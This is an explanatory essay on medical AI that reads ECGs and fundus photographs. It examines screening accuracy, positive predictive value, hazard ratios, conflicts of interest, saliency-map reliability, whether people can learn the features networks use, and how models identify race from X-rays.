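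The Yale network does not seem to work just by recognising groups of people in whom weak hearts are common, another explanation that the eye studies suggest. It began with weights from an earlier network that had learned to predict sex, among other things. If it had relied on sex, its accuracy would have fallen sharply within each sex, as happened with testosterone in Qatar, but its AUC was 0.90 among men and 0.92 among women. The AUC was 0.89 among people aged 65 or over and 0.93 among younger people. It stayed at 0.92 when the researchers left out ECGs with atrial fibrillation, atrial flutter or conduction disorders, so the network was not merely responding to those well-known abnormalities either.

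### What a positive result is worth

Attia and colleagues proposed their network as a screening tool for people without symptoms, and wrote that 3% to 6% of the general population has undetected weak pumping. Suppose doctors screen 10,000 people and 3% of them, or 300, have it. At the published sensitivity of 86.3%, the network flags 259 of them and misses 41. It also wrongly flags 14.3% of the other 9,700, or 1,387 people.

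| | Weak pumping | No weak pumping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 259 | 1,387 | 1,646 |
| Not flagged | 41 | 8,313 | 8,354 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,646 flags, 259 are correct, or about one in six. With the sensitivity and specificity from the meta-analysis, about one in nine would be correct.

A flag raises a person's chance of having a weak heart from 3% to 16%. That is still too low for a doctor to diagnose heart failure or prescribe drugs for it, but an echocardiogram is painless and usually shows whether the heart is weak. Scanning all 10,000 people would take about 33 scans for each case found. Scanning only the flagged people would take about six, but would miss the 41 people with weak hearts whom the network did not flag.

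Doctors also need to consider symptoms when interpreting a negative result. For a person without symptoms, a negative result lowers the chance of weak pumping from 3% to 0.5%. But if a patient has swollen legs and trouble breathing, and the doctor puts the chance at 30%, a negative result lowers it to about 6%, which is still too high to justify cancelling the scan.

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one population to the next. Sangha and colleagues tested their network on several groups with one fixed threshold, and both figures changed a great deal:

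| Group | People with weak pumping | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale test patients | 955 of 11,621 | 0.91 | 89% | 77% | 26% |
| Cedars-Sinai outpatients, Los Angeles | 99 of 879 | 0.90 | 87% | 77% | 33% |
| Lake Regional Hospital inpatients, Missouri | 43 of 100 | 0.90 | 98% | 37% | 54% |
| Community study in Brazil | 30 of 2,577 | 0.95 | 70% | 98% | 26% |

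The AUC hardly varied, but the network wrongly flagged 36 of 57 inpatients in Missouri and only 61 of 2,547 people in Brazil. With the sensitivity and specificity measured at Yale, about 4% of the flags in Brazil would have been right, but 26% were. Hospital patients whose hearts pump normally often have other illnesses that alter the ECG, which probably explains many of the extra false alarms. The Brazilian group is the closest to the people a screening programme would test, but it included only 30 cases, so the sensitivity measured there is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way.

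A threshold can also be too strict for a new group, as the Mayo model's was in Russia. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* (2026) tested two models on 1,763 women. Although their AUCs were high, at 0.87 and 0.93, one model detected only 46% of the women with weak hearts and the other 64%.

Published accuracy figures also tend to leave out the tracings that a model can't process. Carter and colleagues tested a device that rejected 2,040 of 16,000 ECGs, mostly because of a filter setting on the recording machine. When they counted every rejection as an error, sensitivity fell from 84.5% to 76.5% and specificity from 83.6% to 72.7%. This count is deliberately pessimistic, since a clinic could often record the ECG again, but it gives a better idea of what happens when a hospital runs the software on every ECG it has.

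### False alarms and later disease

Some people who count as false alarms do have a heart problem. The cut-off for weak pumping, an ejection fraction of 40%, divides a continuous scale, and a heart at 42% isn't healthy. In the study by Carter and colleagues, the device flagged 92% of people with an ejection fraction of 30% or less and 14% of those at 50% or more. Their counts imply that it also flagged about half of those just above the cut-off. At Yale, 23% of the people counted as false alarms had an ejection fraction between 40% and 50%.

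Developers also claim that when the network flags people whose scans are normal, it has detected their disease before ultrasound can. Their main evidence is the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly new cases appear in two groups. Among the Mayo patients without weak pumping, those with a positive output later developed it at 4.1 times the rate of those with a negative one (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). Friedman told Mayo Clinic that the test predicted future disease "presumably by identifying very early, subtle EKG changes". His explanation for the measured difference is a conjecture.

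The ratio has other possible explanations. Older people, and people who have had a heart attack or years of high blood pressure, are more likely both to have an unusual ECG and to develop a weak heart. A network could flag them because of their general condition, without detecting an early stage of the disease.

Sangha and colleagues tested part of this alternative. Their hazard ratio was 3.9, close to Mayo's. It fell to 2.3 after they adjusted for age, sex and the ejection fraction on the first scan, so those three factors explained much of the original association. The remaining ratio has a confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not adjust for earlier heart attacks, blood pressure, diabetes or kidney disease, and doing so might reduce the ratio further.

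The Yale patients had no scheduled repeat scans, which adds some doubt to the results. Doctors ordered further scans for 46% of the flagged people and 36% of the others, presumably because of symptoms or known illness. Among those scanned again, 23.5% of the flagged group and 6.8% of the unflagged group developed weak pumping over a median follow-up of 3.2 years. The 23.5% figure excludes flagged people who stayed well and never returned for a scan.

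In *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, König, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis in Leipzig using another group's network. They included only people whose first scan showed an ejection fraction of at least 50%, so borderline hearts could not account for the result. The hazard ratio for later decline was 4.0, but the team had chosen the threshold using the same patients, which tends to inflate the figure. The link between the network's score and later decline weakened only slightly when they adjusted for age, sex and the first ejection fraction.

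The Leipzig data also show that a fourfold ratio can still mean a small risk for one person. Only 4.2% of these patients, whose first scans were normal, developed weak pumping during follow-up, and half of the second scans took place within about a year. Of those above the threshold, 9% did, so a doctor who told them all that their hearts would weaken would have been wrong about ten times for every time they were right. The AUC was 0.68 for predicting later decline and 0.88 for detecting weak pumping that was already present.

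A better study would scan flagged and unflagged people at fixed intervals, whatever their symptoms, and the staff who measured the scans would not know the network's output. The researchers would match the two groups on age, sex, exact ejection fraction, previous heart attacks, blood pressure, diabetes and any abnormality that a cardiologist had already noted on the ECG. If flagged people still declined faster, the network would be adding information their doctors lacked. Magnetic resonance scans at the start could show whether some flagged people already had scarring that ultrasound had missed. That would support early detection much more directly than a hazard ratio can.

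A false alarm needs such evidence before it can be treated as an early sign of illness, because if every false alarm were treated that way, no result could count against the model. At Yale, 861 of the 1,125 flagged people who had another scan had not developed weak pumping. Some of the 264 who did would have developed it anyway. If the adjusted ratio of 2.3 is right, a rough calculation puts the expected number at about 11 in every 100, compared with the 23 or 24 who actually declined. So the flag was associated with about 12 additional cases per 100 people, and roughly 76 of the 100 were still false alarms after three years.

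Companies have begun to advertise ratios of this kind. Cardiac Interventions Today's *AccurKardia’s AK-AVS AI-Enabled ECG Model Detects Aortic Stenosis Years Before TAVR* (2026) relays a press release about aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. People with a positive ECG output and a negative echocardiogram had 4.4 times the risk of a later hospital admission for the condition. As in Leipzig, most of the flagged people could still be unaffected despite such a ratio.

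### New models and new targets in 2026

Much of the recent technical work uses foundation models, networks that first learn the general features of ECGs from a very large collection and then train on a smaller set with scan results. Bollmann and colleagues report AUCs of 0.93 to 0.96 for several of them, so the gain in accuracy since 2019 has been small. The models' main advantage is that they need fewer labelled examples. The network in *An ECG foundation model for generalizable cardiac function prediction across the lifespan*, trained mostly on children's ECGs, reached an AUC of 0.80 after training on only 100 labelled tracings, and 0.94 with more. On adults from elsewhere, it scored 0.83 before any local training. Errors in the labels may limit further progress, since two people measuring the same heart by ultrasound can get different ejection fractions.

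The model that drew the most press attention came from Imperial College London, whose researchers presented it at a cardiology congress in August. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI finds hidden heart disease in under two seconds*, the team first gave the network 10.6 million ECGs together with the clinical reports describing them. Those reports contain what people had seen in the tracings. The network then trained on 72,475 ECGs linked to heart scans, and only this second stage could teach it something that the human readers hadn't written down. The charity, which funded the research, reported results for two groups of American patients:

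| Condition | Measure | 5,442 patients | 61,520 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pumping | Sensitivity | 77% | 81% |
| Weak pumping | AUC | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Aortic stenosis | Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Aortic stenosis | AUC | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The charity's summary says the model identified "up to 90 per cent" of patients with a common valve disease. That figure comes from the smaller group. The larger group had eleven times as many people, and there sensitivity was 80% and the AUC fell to 0.73.

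The announcement gives no specificity, so readers can't tell how many healthy people the model flagged. A sensitivity on its own says little, because a model that flagged everyone would score 100%. The bell-curve assumption used earlier for the eye photographs gives a rough estimate of the missing figure:

specificity = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(sensitivity))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For aortic stenosis in the larger group this gives Φ(0.867 − 0.842), or about 51%. The model would be flagging about half of the people without the disease. If 3% of those screened had aortic stenosis, roughly one flag in twenty would be right. For weak pumping in the same group the estimated specificity is 82%, similar to that of other models. The real scores may not follow bell curves, and the team could settle the matter by publishing the counts.

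A narrowed valve could plausibly leave some sign on the ECG. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (2026) explains that the heart muscle thickens as it pushes against the obstruction, which affects the tracing. But long-standing high blood pressure also thickens the muscle, which may be one reason a narrowed valve is harder to pick out.

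The Imperial team is now testing its model on 590 patients. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *AI tool that can spot heart disease in less than 2 seconds* (2026) lists six hospitals in London and Bristol that will take part. The trust and the charity say that the model cannot diagnose or rule out disease by itself, and that a high-risk output would lead to an echocardiogram.

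Another group has applied the method to transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle. Doctors often miss the disease until the damage is advanced, and confirming it can require a nuclear scan. *AI Flags Rare Heart Disease From Basic ECGs* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study, which was published in JAMA. The researchers trained a network on ECG pictures from 11,291 Yale patients, 293 of whom had the disease. When they tested it on 44,123 later patients, the AUC was 0.84, the sensitivity 72% and the specificity 86%. In five outside groups, the AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.89.

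The network was somewhat worse at the distinctions that matter most to a cardiologist. Its AUC was 0.81 for telling amyloid disease from conditions that resemble it, such as severe aortic stenosis, and 0.78 among patients whom doctors had already referred for the nuclear scan. If 1% of the people screened had amyloid disease, about one in twenty of those flagged would have it, based on the published sensitivity and specificity.

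The researchers tried to reduce false alarms by adding a second model that reads echocardiograms. In the group where they tested this sequence, the positive predictive value rose from 24% to 66%, while sensitivity fell from 84% to 68%. A flag is more reliable after two tests, but each test misses some patients.

Screening fewer low-risk people also reduces false alarms. *An artificial intelligence model demonstrates the potential for improving the efficiency* (Xi, 2026) reports on a model that uses health records to choose patients for ECG screening. The preprint *TARGET-AI* describes such a system, in which one network, trained on the coded medical histories of 159,322 people, selects likely candidates and a second checks their ECGs for 27 types of structural heart disease. Among 5,198 people referred for a first echocardiogram, the selection cut false alarms by a median of 87.8% across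 the diseases. Among 33,518 UK Biobank participants, it cut them by 61.7%.

Part of any such reduction is automatic, because people who aren't screened can't be false alarms. But any ill people whom the first step leaves out will be missed. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 people, health records narrow the group to 3,000, including 240 of the 300 people with weak hearts. Screening only those 3,000 with the Mayo network would cut false alarms from 1,387 to 395, and about a third of the people flagged would have weak hearts. But missed cases would rise from 41 to 93. According to the preprint's abstract, targeting preserved sensitivity in UK Biobank, but the abstract doesn't include a similar finding for the hospital patients, for whom the reduction in false alarms was larger.

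### Who stands to gain

Many of the researchers who produced these figures have a financial interest in them. Mayo Clinic has licensed its ECG algorithms to the company Anumana, and Attia, Friedman and other inventors may profit from sales. Anumana also paid for the four-site test by Carter and colleagues. Mayo Clinic held the data and Anumana took no part in the analysis, but four Anumana employees are among the paper's authors. At Yale, Veer Sangha and Rohan Khera have applied for a patent on detecting hidden heart disease from ECG images, and Khera founded a health technology company, Evidence2Health.

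The Imperial group has set up a company, Cardiovolt.ai, to sell its models, according to Mundell in *Cardiovolt.ai turns heart traces into powerful diagnostic tools*. The company has raised £1.4 million. Fu Siong Ng, the senior investigator on the work presented in August, is its chief medical officer. Arunashis Sau, the chief scientific officer, said the team had looked for "things that no cardiologist, no matter how expert, can do".

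Such interests are a reason to give extra weight to tests by outsiders. König and colleagues, who had not built the network they tested, published its 9% predictive value for later disease alongside the fourfold hazard ratio. The interests don't make a result wrong, however, and a hospital can check a claim about ejection fraction against its own echocardiograms.

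## Tests of whether people can see the signal or learn to

Only an experiment on people can test Sau's claim about what no cardiologist can do. Similar claims are common. Pathway Labs, which sells EchoNext, announced in June 2026 that the model detects heart conditions "that clinicians cannot". The review *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* calls the ECG patterns that networks use "imperceptible to human readers", but the same passage lists signs of valve disease that doctors already read from the tracing, such as an enlarged left atrium and delayed conduction.

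Clinicians may miss a finding because nobody has taught them to look for it, or because the eye cannot detect it even with training. A network's accuracy shows that the photograph or tracing contains the information, but not how much of it a person could use.

### From a network's output to features a person can look for

The fullest test so far concerns identifying sex from eye photographs. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what a network uses to tell men's eyes from women's, and then to teach it to people. They trained a network on 3,306 of 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes and kept the rest for tuning and testing. Its AUC was 0.66 on new photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on new ones from Vancouver General Hospital. As expected, a second network trained on shuffled labels did no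 better than chance.

They then made heat maps from the network, which highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. They also used a program to alter real photographs step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". Photographs altered towards "male" gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc, while the disc faded in those altered towards "female". Based on what they saw, the researchers wrote 14 hypotheses about measurable features, for example that men's retinal vessels have more branches.

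Impressions of this sort are subjective, so the team checked them on photographs that had played no part in building the network. They measured the features in 100 photographs, carried forward nine that differed between the sexes, and measured those again in 400 more. Five held up. The table gives the gap between the male and female averages in standard deviations, for those five and for one that failed:

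| Feature | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Points where vessels join or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Area covered by vessels in the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darkness of the ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Size of the optic disc (not confirmed) | 0.71 | 0.12 |

Every difference shrank in the second test. In a set of only 100 photographs, some features pass partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new photographs. The p-values in the second test match one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible here because each hypothesis had a direction, but only three of the five would have passed with two-sided tests.

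Even the largest confirmed difference is of little use by itself. It is 0.30 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.58 by the bell-curve formula used earlier. If someone compared a man's eye with a woman's, counted the vessel junctions and ends perfectly, and always picked the eye with more, they would choose the man's eye 58 times in 100.

### What people learned in 15 minutes

The team recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of eye photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and chose the man's, with no time limit and no feedback. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the lay group 52.0%, and neither score was distinguishable from guessing. Everyone then watched a short presentation on the new features and practised on 50 pairs, with the correct answer shown after each choice. This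 took about 15 minutes. On another 100-pair test, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the lay group 66.2%.

Years of examining retinas had therefore taught the ophthalmologists almost nothing about how to tell a patient's sex from one, and gave them no advantage in learning to do so. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on day-old chicks, which professionals take years to learn to sex. Novices did as well as the professionals once researchers had identified a telling feature and explained it, so the hard part was finding that feature.

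A network's AUC is also the share of pairs it judges correctly, so 66% correct is equivalent to an AUC of 0.66. After 15 minutes, people had matched the study's own network on the public collection and come within seven points of it on the hospital photographs. They were still far behind Google's model, the largest, which had an AUC of 0.97. In 100 pairs, a trained reader would make about 34 mistakes and Google's model about three.

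The comparison is rough because the people and the networks judged different photographs. Delavari and colleagues suggest that their readers may have learned all there was to learn from the network, but equal scores can't show that. The five features don't seem to explain how well people did. The same formula gives a score of about 65% for a reader who measures all five perfectly, assuming the features vary independently. Three of them are counts or lengths of the same vessels, and treating those as one feature lowers the figure to about 62%, which is less than people scored judging by eye.

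The photographs in the reader test may have shown unusually clear differences, or the 50 practice pairs may have taught people something that wasn't in the presentation. A comparison group that practised with the answers but heard nothing about vessels or dark rings could have settled this, but the study didn't have one. Scores were higher during practice (74% for the ophthalmologists and 80% for the lay group) than afterwards, so the practice pairs may have been easier, or people may have forgotten some of what they had learned within minutes.

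This result is sometimes reported without the improvement after training. For example, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that ophthalmologists cannot detect sex above chance, which was true only before the training.

### Measured features and an online quiz

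Japanese researchers had already tested features that eye doctors knew how to measure. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) photographed the right eyes of 76 men and 36 women, with an average age of 26. They measured the colour around the optic disc, the shape of the disc and the angles at which the main vessels leave it. Women's retinas were greener and bluer near the disc, and their upper outer artery ran closer to the centre of the retina. A formula that combined seven of the measurements distinguished women from men with an AUC of 0.78.

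An observer marked points on each photograph, software turned them into numbers, and the formula weighed those numbers, so no person judged sex by eye, despite the paper's title. Delavari and colleagues also object that the group compared some 40 measurements without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few of the differences may be due to chance. The approach has nonetheless worked in a larger population. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters and body height* puts the figure for measured features at 80.4%, against 97% for AI, and concludes that the known features are insufficient. The group now combines these features into a "fundus sex index" between 0 and 1. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) applied it to 1,653 healthy eyes in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*.

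The information people miss may consist of many small differences. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) photographed 109 children every year and took 54 measurements from each picture. A formula that combined measurements to predict a child's sex had an AUC of 0.56 at age eight and a half, 0.46 at nine and a half, 0.66 at ten and a half and 0.73 at eleven and a half. Even at the oldest age, only five of the measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and the two groups overlapped heavily on each. The timing suggests that puberty produces much of the difference, which would mean the difference is in the eye and not an effect of the camera.

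Weak independent features can add up to a strong signal, because their combined separation grows with the square root of their number. The best feature in Delavari's second test had a separation of 0.30 standard deviations, and an AUC of 0.97 requires 2.66. Reaching that would take (2.66 / 0.30)², or about 79, independent features of the same strength, which is more than anyone could weigh at a glance. The Google network might equally rely on one or two strong features that researchers have not yet identified.

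Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) looked for such features using their own network, which identified sex correctly in 82.9% of UK Biobank photographs. Their paper, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, was a reply to the Japanese paper and had the same title. They tested several explanations for the network's performance and discarded most. One they discarded was that the network detects a patchy texture in women's retinas, caused by each cell switching off one of its two X chromosomes. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so lack this texture, but the network still classified 33 of 36 of their photographs as female. The team also drew boxes around the optic disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, and found that the sizes of the boxes and the distance between them hardly distinguished the sexes. The angle between the upper and lower veins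 on the nasal side of the disc looked more promising.

They taught this angle and other visible features in an online quiz, with a tutorial, 50 practice photographs and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54%, only just above chance, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. The best participants reached around 70%, but luck could explain their scores, because among 210 people with a true success rate of 54%, a few would score that high on 50 photographs.

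Scores on this quiz and in the Canadian experiment differ partly because quiz-takers judged photographs one at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. On the bell-curve assumption, 66% correct in pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs. The remaining seven points could reflect better lessons, clearer photographs or more attentive volunteers in the Canadian experiment. The two tests make it likely that people can learn some of the signal, but how much is uncertain.

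### What a heat map can and cannot show

Both teams got their ideas partly from heat maps. The simplest kind starts with a trained network and one photograph. A program calculates how much the network's score *S* would change if each pixel *x* became slightly brighter:

E(x) = ∂S / ∂x

It then colours the pixels by the size of the result. A variant called Grad-CAM does the calculation at the last layer of filters instead of at the pixels, which gives a smoother but blurrier map. Guided backpropagation works back through the layers to the pixels and discards negative values as it goes, which gives crisp outlines. Delavari and colleagues multiplied the two maps together, a method known as Guided Grad-CAM.

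In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested such methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that depends on what the network learned should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same picture throughout. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in any image without using a network.

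This matters for the eye studies because the rim of the optic disc and the blood vessels are among the sharpest edges in a fundus photograph. A method that behaves like an edge detector would tend to highlight them whether or not the network used them. Dieck and colleagues avoided this problem by covering one part of the photograph at a time with a grey square and recording how the network's score changed. In 120 photographs, the area around the disc mattered in about 80% and the centre of the macula in about half. So the optic disc seems to be involved, though the heat maps in the Canadian study were weak evidence for it.

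*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) responded to the criticism of guided backpropagation by repeating the check on pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so the result of the check depends on the task. The paper adds that any method is hard to grade because nobody knows what the correct map would be.

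Even a faithful map shows only where the network's evidence is, not what it is. If a map highlights the vessels, the network may be using their number, width, colour or angle. In their 2025 study of 2,967 photographs of eyes with diabetic damage, Delavari and colleagues found that the maps highlighted the macula in women, and the disc and outer vessels in men. They suggested that diabetes may damage the eyes of men and women differently, but acknowledged that the maps could not identify the features involved. This time they did not follow up with measurements. Their 2023 paper also mentions an earlier network whose evidence was mostly in the macula for women and in the disc for men, with no reference to diabetes, so the pattern may be unrelated to the disease.

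### Pictures that exaggerate one feature at a time

Generated images can come closer to showing what the network uses. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), a Google study, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues began with networks that already predicted well, with AUCs above about 0.8. For each network, they trained a second one, called a generator, to redraw a photograph so that it looked like the original and got the same score from the first network. A program raised and lowered each of the generator's many internal settings, redrew the picture, and kept the settings that most consistently changed the score. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then watched animations in which a single feature grew stronger or weaker.

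Doctors already knew about some of the features, such as the wider retinal veins that raised the score for smoking and the narrower arteries that raised the score for high blood pressure. For sex, the score for "male" rose as the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, became easier to see. Lang and colleagues thought this contradicted earlier research and suspected a quirk of the UK Biobank data. But Yamashita and colleagues had measured something similar in Japan, where men's retinas were redder near the disc, and they attributed it to a thinner choroid that lets its vessels show through. The darker ring that Delavari and colleagues confirmed in men is also consistent with this, because a retina that reflects less green and blue light looks redder, and it looks darker in a grey version of the photograph. The three studies used different methods and populations, so their agreement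 is better evidence than any of the pictures alone.

The same technique exposed a shortcut in a model that reads photographs of the outside of the eye. Thicker eyeliner raised the model's score for low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It also raised the score for female sex, and women of childbearing age often have low haemoglobin. No doctor would accept eyeliner as a sign of anaemia, so making the signal visible gave a reason to distrust the model.

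On chest X-rays, more conspicuous bones raised the score for Black race. The panel declined to call this a biological difference, since the environment also affects bone density. A change in the position of the collarbones moved the score in the opposite direction to what the panel expected, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

In some cases the experts could see a picture change but could not describe the change or make sense of it. Such a signal can't be taught in words, though people might still learn it from examples. Lang and colleagues did not test whether their panel could sort new photographs after watching the animations.

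### Whether an explanation predicts anything

Critics doubt that such pictures explain a network at all. Delavari and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam whose title calls current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope". Delavari's group accepts much of the criticism, agreeing that heat maps show only locations and that people interpret altered images subjectively. They therefore use the pictures to form guesses, which they test on new data. A misleading heat map may still waste some effort, but the guess it prompts doesn't become a finding unless the measurements confirm it.

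In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard by treating a heat map as a measurement and reserving the word "explanation" for a plain-language description that lets someone predict the network's output. They tested a network that estimates risk from slides of bowel cancer. The accepted explanation was that tumour cells invading fat raise the score, while healthy glands and immune cells lower it. The team moved a small window across the slides to bring one feature at a time into view. Fat raised the score as predicted. Healthy glands also raised it, contrary to the explanation, and immune cells sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

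They also gave the explanation to a language model and had it predict the network's scores for 132 pieces of tissue. Its AUC was 0.62, the same as with a one-line version and not much better than the 0.55 from a deliberately absurd explanation about cows and camels. An explanation can therefore sound right to a pathologist and still predict the network's scores poorly in ordinary cases, though the medical explanation did much better on the 29 most extreme pieces, with an AUC of 0.79.

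The eye experiments scored people against the patient's true sex, so they didn't quite test an explanation of the network. Such a test would check whether trained readers could predict the network's outputs, including its mistakes. Dieck and colleagues came closest by comparing how confidently people and the network classified the same photographs. They found no significant correlation, so people and the network may have relied on different cues.

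### Cardiologists against EchoNext

Cardiologists start from a stronger position than the ophthalmologists did, since reading ECGs is part of their job. EchoNext is an AI model that looks for signs of structural heart disease in ECGs, which includes weak pumping, faulty valves, thickened walls and high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) announced the model's FDA clearance on 23 June. JUCM's *AI Model Expands ECG's Diagnostic Potential* describes a comparison on 3,200 ECGs in which the model was right 77.3% of the time and 13 cardiologists were right 64.0% of the time.

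Whether 64% is a good score depends on how many of the patients were ill. In a public set of ECGs from the same hospital system, 43% of patients had structural disease. If the test had a similar mix, someone who always answered "healthy" would have scored 57%, so the cardiologists would have been getting some information from the tracings, but not much. The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether their errors were mostly missed disease or false alarms. As JUCM points out, they had only the ECG, without the history and examination a doctor would normally have.

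The cardiologists' accuracy rose to 69% when they saw EchoNext's score, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*, but this was still eight points below the model alone. The cardiologists had no way to tell which of the model's warnings were right. If the cases were comparable, they must have overruled the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

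Some of the model's advantage may come from information that cardiologists can also use, rather than from hidden patterns. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested EchoNext-Mini, a public version with the same design. Besides the tracing, it takes the patient's age, sex and standard ECG measurements. In 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital, its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.82 on the developers' own test set.

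The model had its lowest AUC, 0.68, for thickened heart walls, which have well-known signs on the ECG. Its AUC for weak pumping, which has no named ECG shape, was 0.84. Whether a condition has a named sign is therefore a poor guide to how much information about it a tracing holds. Otabor and colleagues also found that the public version's probabilities for single conditions were far too high, averaging 40% for aortic stenosis in a group where 5% had it. The model ranked patients fairly well, but a doctor who took its probabilities at face value would be misled.

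The experiment with the 13 cardiologists measured their performance with and without the score, but did not train them. The six criteria that Katsushika and colleagues extracted from their ECG models would be an obvious thing to teach, and the eye studies show how to measure whether the teaching worked.

### Unseen and unseeable

No experiment can prove that people can't learn to see a signal, because better training might succeed where earlier training failed. But people have made more progress in learning to see some signals than others.

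As far as the evidence shows, no one has been taught to identify race from chest X-rays. The main study, led by Judy Gichoya, lists experiments on neural networks and apparently none on human readers. Radiologists don't try to identify race, so their not having noticed it is weak evidence that they couldn't. Ophthalmologists hadn't noticed that retinal images reveal a patient's sex either.

People can partly learn to tell a person's sex from eye photographs. They can probably also learn to detect some structural heart disease from ECGs, since cardiologists already do so without special training. The Yale network also succeeded on shrunken pictures of ECGs, which suggests that at least some of the signal is large enough for people to see.

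People have not yet found the features that explain the gap between their 66% and the network's 97% in identifying sex. Ipek Oruc, the senior researcher on the Canadian study, told the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health that there must be further differences to discover. If these are a few strong features, longer training might close much of the gap. If they are dozens of weak ones, no amount of training is likely to, but software could measure each one and show how it reached its result. A clinician could then check any single measurement against the photograph, though nobody could judge the total by eye.

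## Experiments on how models tell race from X-rays

No one yet knows what neural networks use to identify race from X-rays, although researchers have tested most of the obvious candidates. In the main study, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) first measured how well networks identify race, then isolated or removed possible clues one at a time.

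Gichoya and colleagues used three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (53,073 patients, 17% Black), CheXpert from Stanford (65,400 patients, 5% Black) and a set from Emory University in Atlanta (90,518 patients, 47% Black). They labelled the X-rays with the race patients had reported for themselves rather than genetic ancestry, because discrimination depends on how people see themselves and one another, and because doctors almost never know a patient's ancestry. They left out Hispanic patients, whom the hospitals had recorded inconsistently, and groups with too few patients, such as Native Americans. The results therefore apply to three categories, Asian, Black and white, as American hospitals record them.

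| Images | Patients tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Same collection as the training data | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray | Another hospital system | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | Same collection | 0.96 |
| Chest CT | Two other collections | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| X-ray of the neck | Same collection | 0.91 |
| X-ray of the hand | Same collection | 0.87 |
| Mammogram | Same collection | 0.81 |

For chest X-rays, each AUC measures how well the network separates one group from the other two. The AUCs were lowest for Asian patients at Emory when the network had been trained on data from elsewhere. The datasets for other types of image included only Black and white patients, and some were small. One of the two outside CT datasets had 23 Black patients, so the true value behind its AUC of 0.90 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.96.

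Radiologists do no better than chance at telling a patient's race from X-rays, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found much more information about race in a chest X-ray model than in radiologists' judgements.

### Ruling out known differences

Black and white Americans differ on average in build, bone density and rates of some diseases, and any of these could affect an X-ray. The researchers tested whether such factors explained the networks' predictions. They gave a statistical model a suspected factor without any image, to see whether it could predict race from that factor alone. They also removed the factor from the images, or compared only patients who were alike in it, to see whether the networks could still predict race.

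None of the factors was nearly enough by itself:

| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |

*Reading Race*, the study's preprint by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), also tests whether the presence of a body-mass index in a patient's record predicts race. It could if hospitals weighed and measured patients of one race more often. But it predicted race with an AUC of only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

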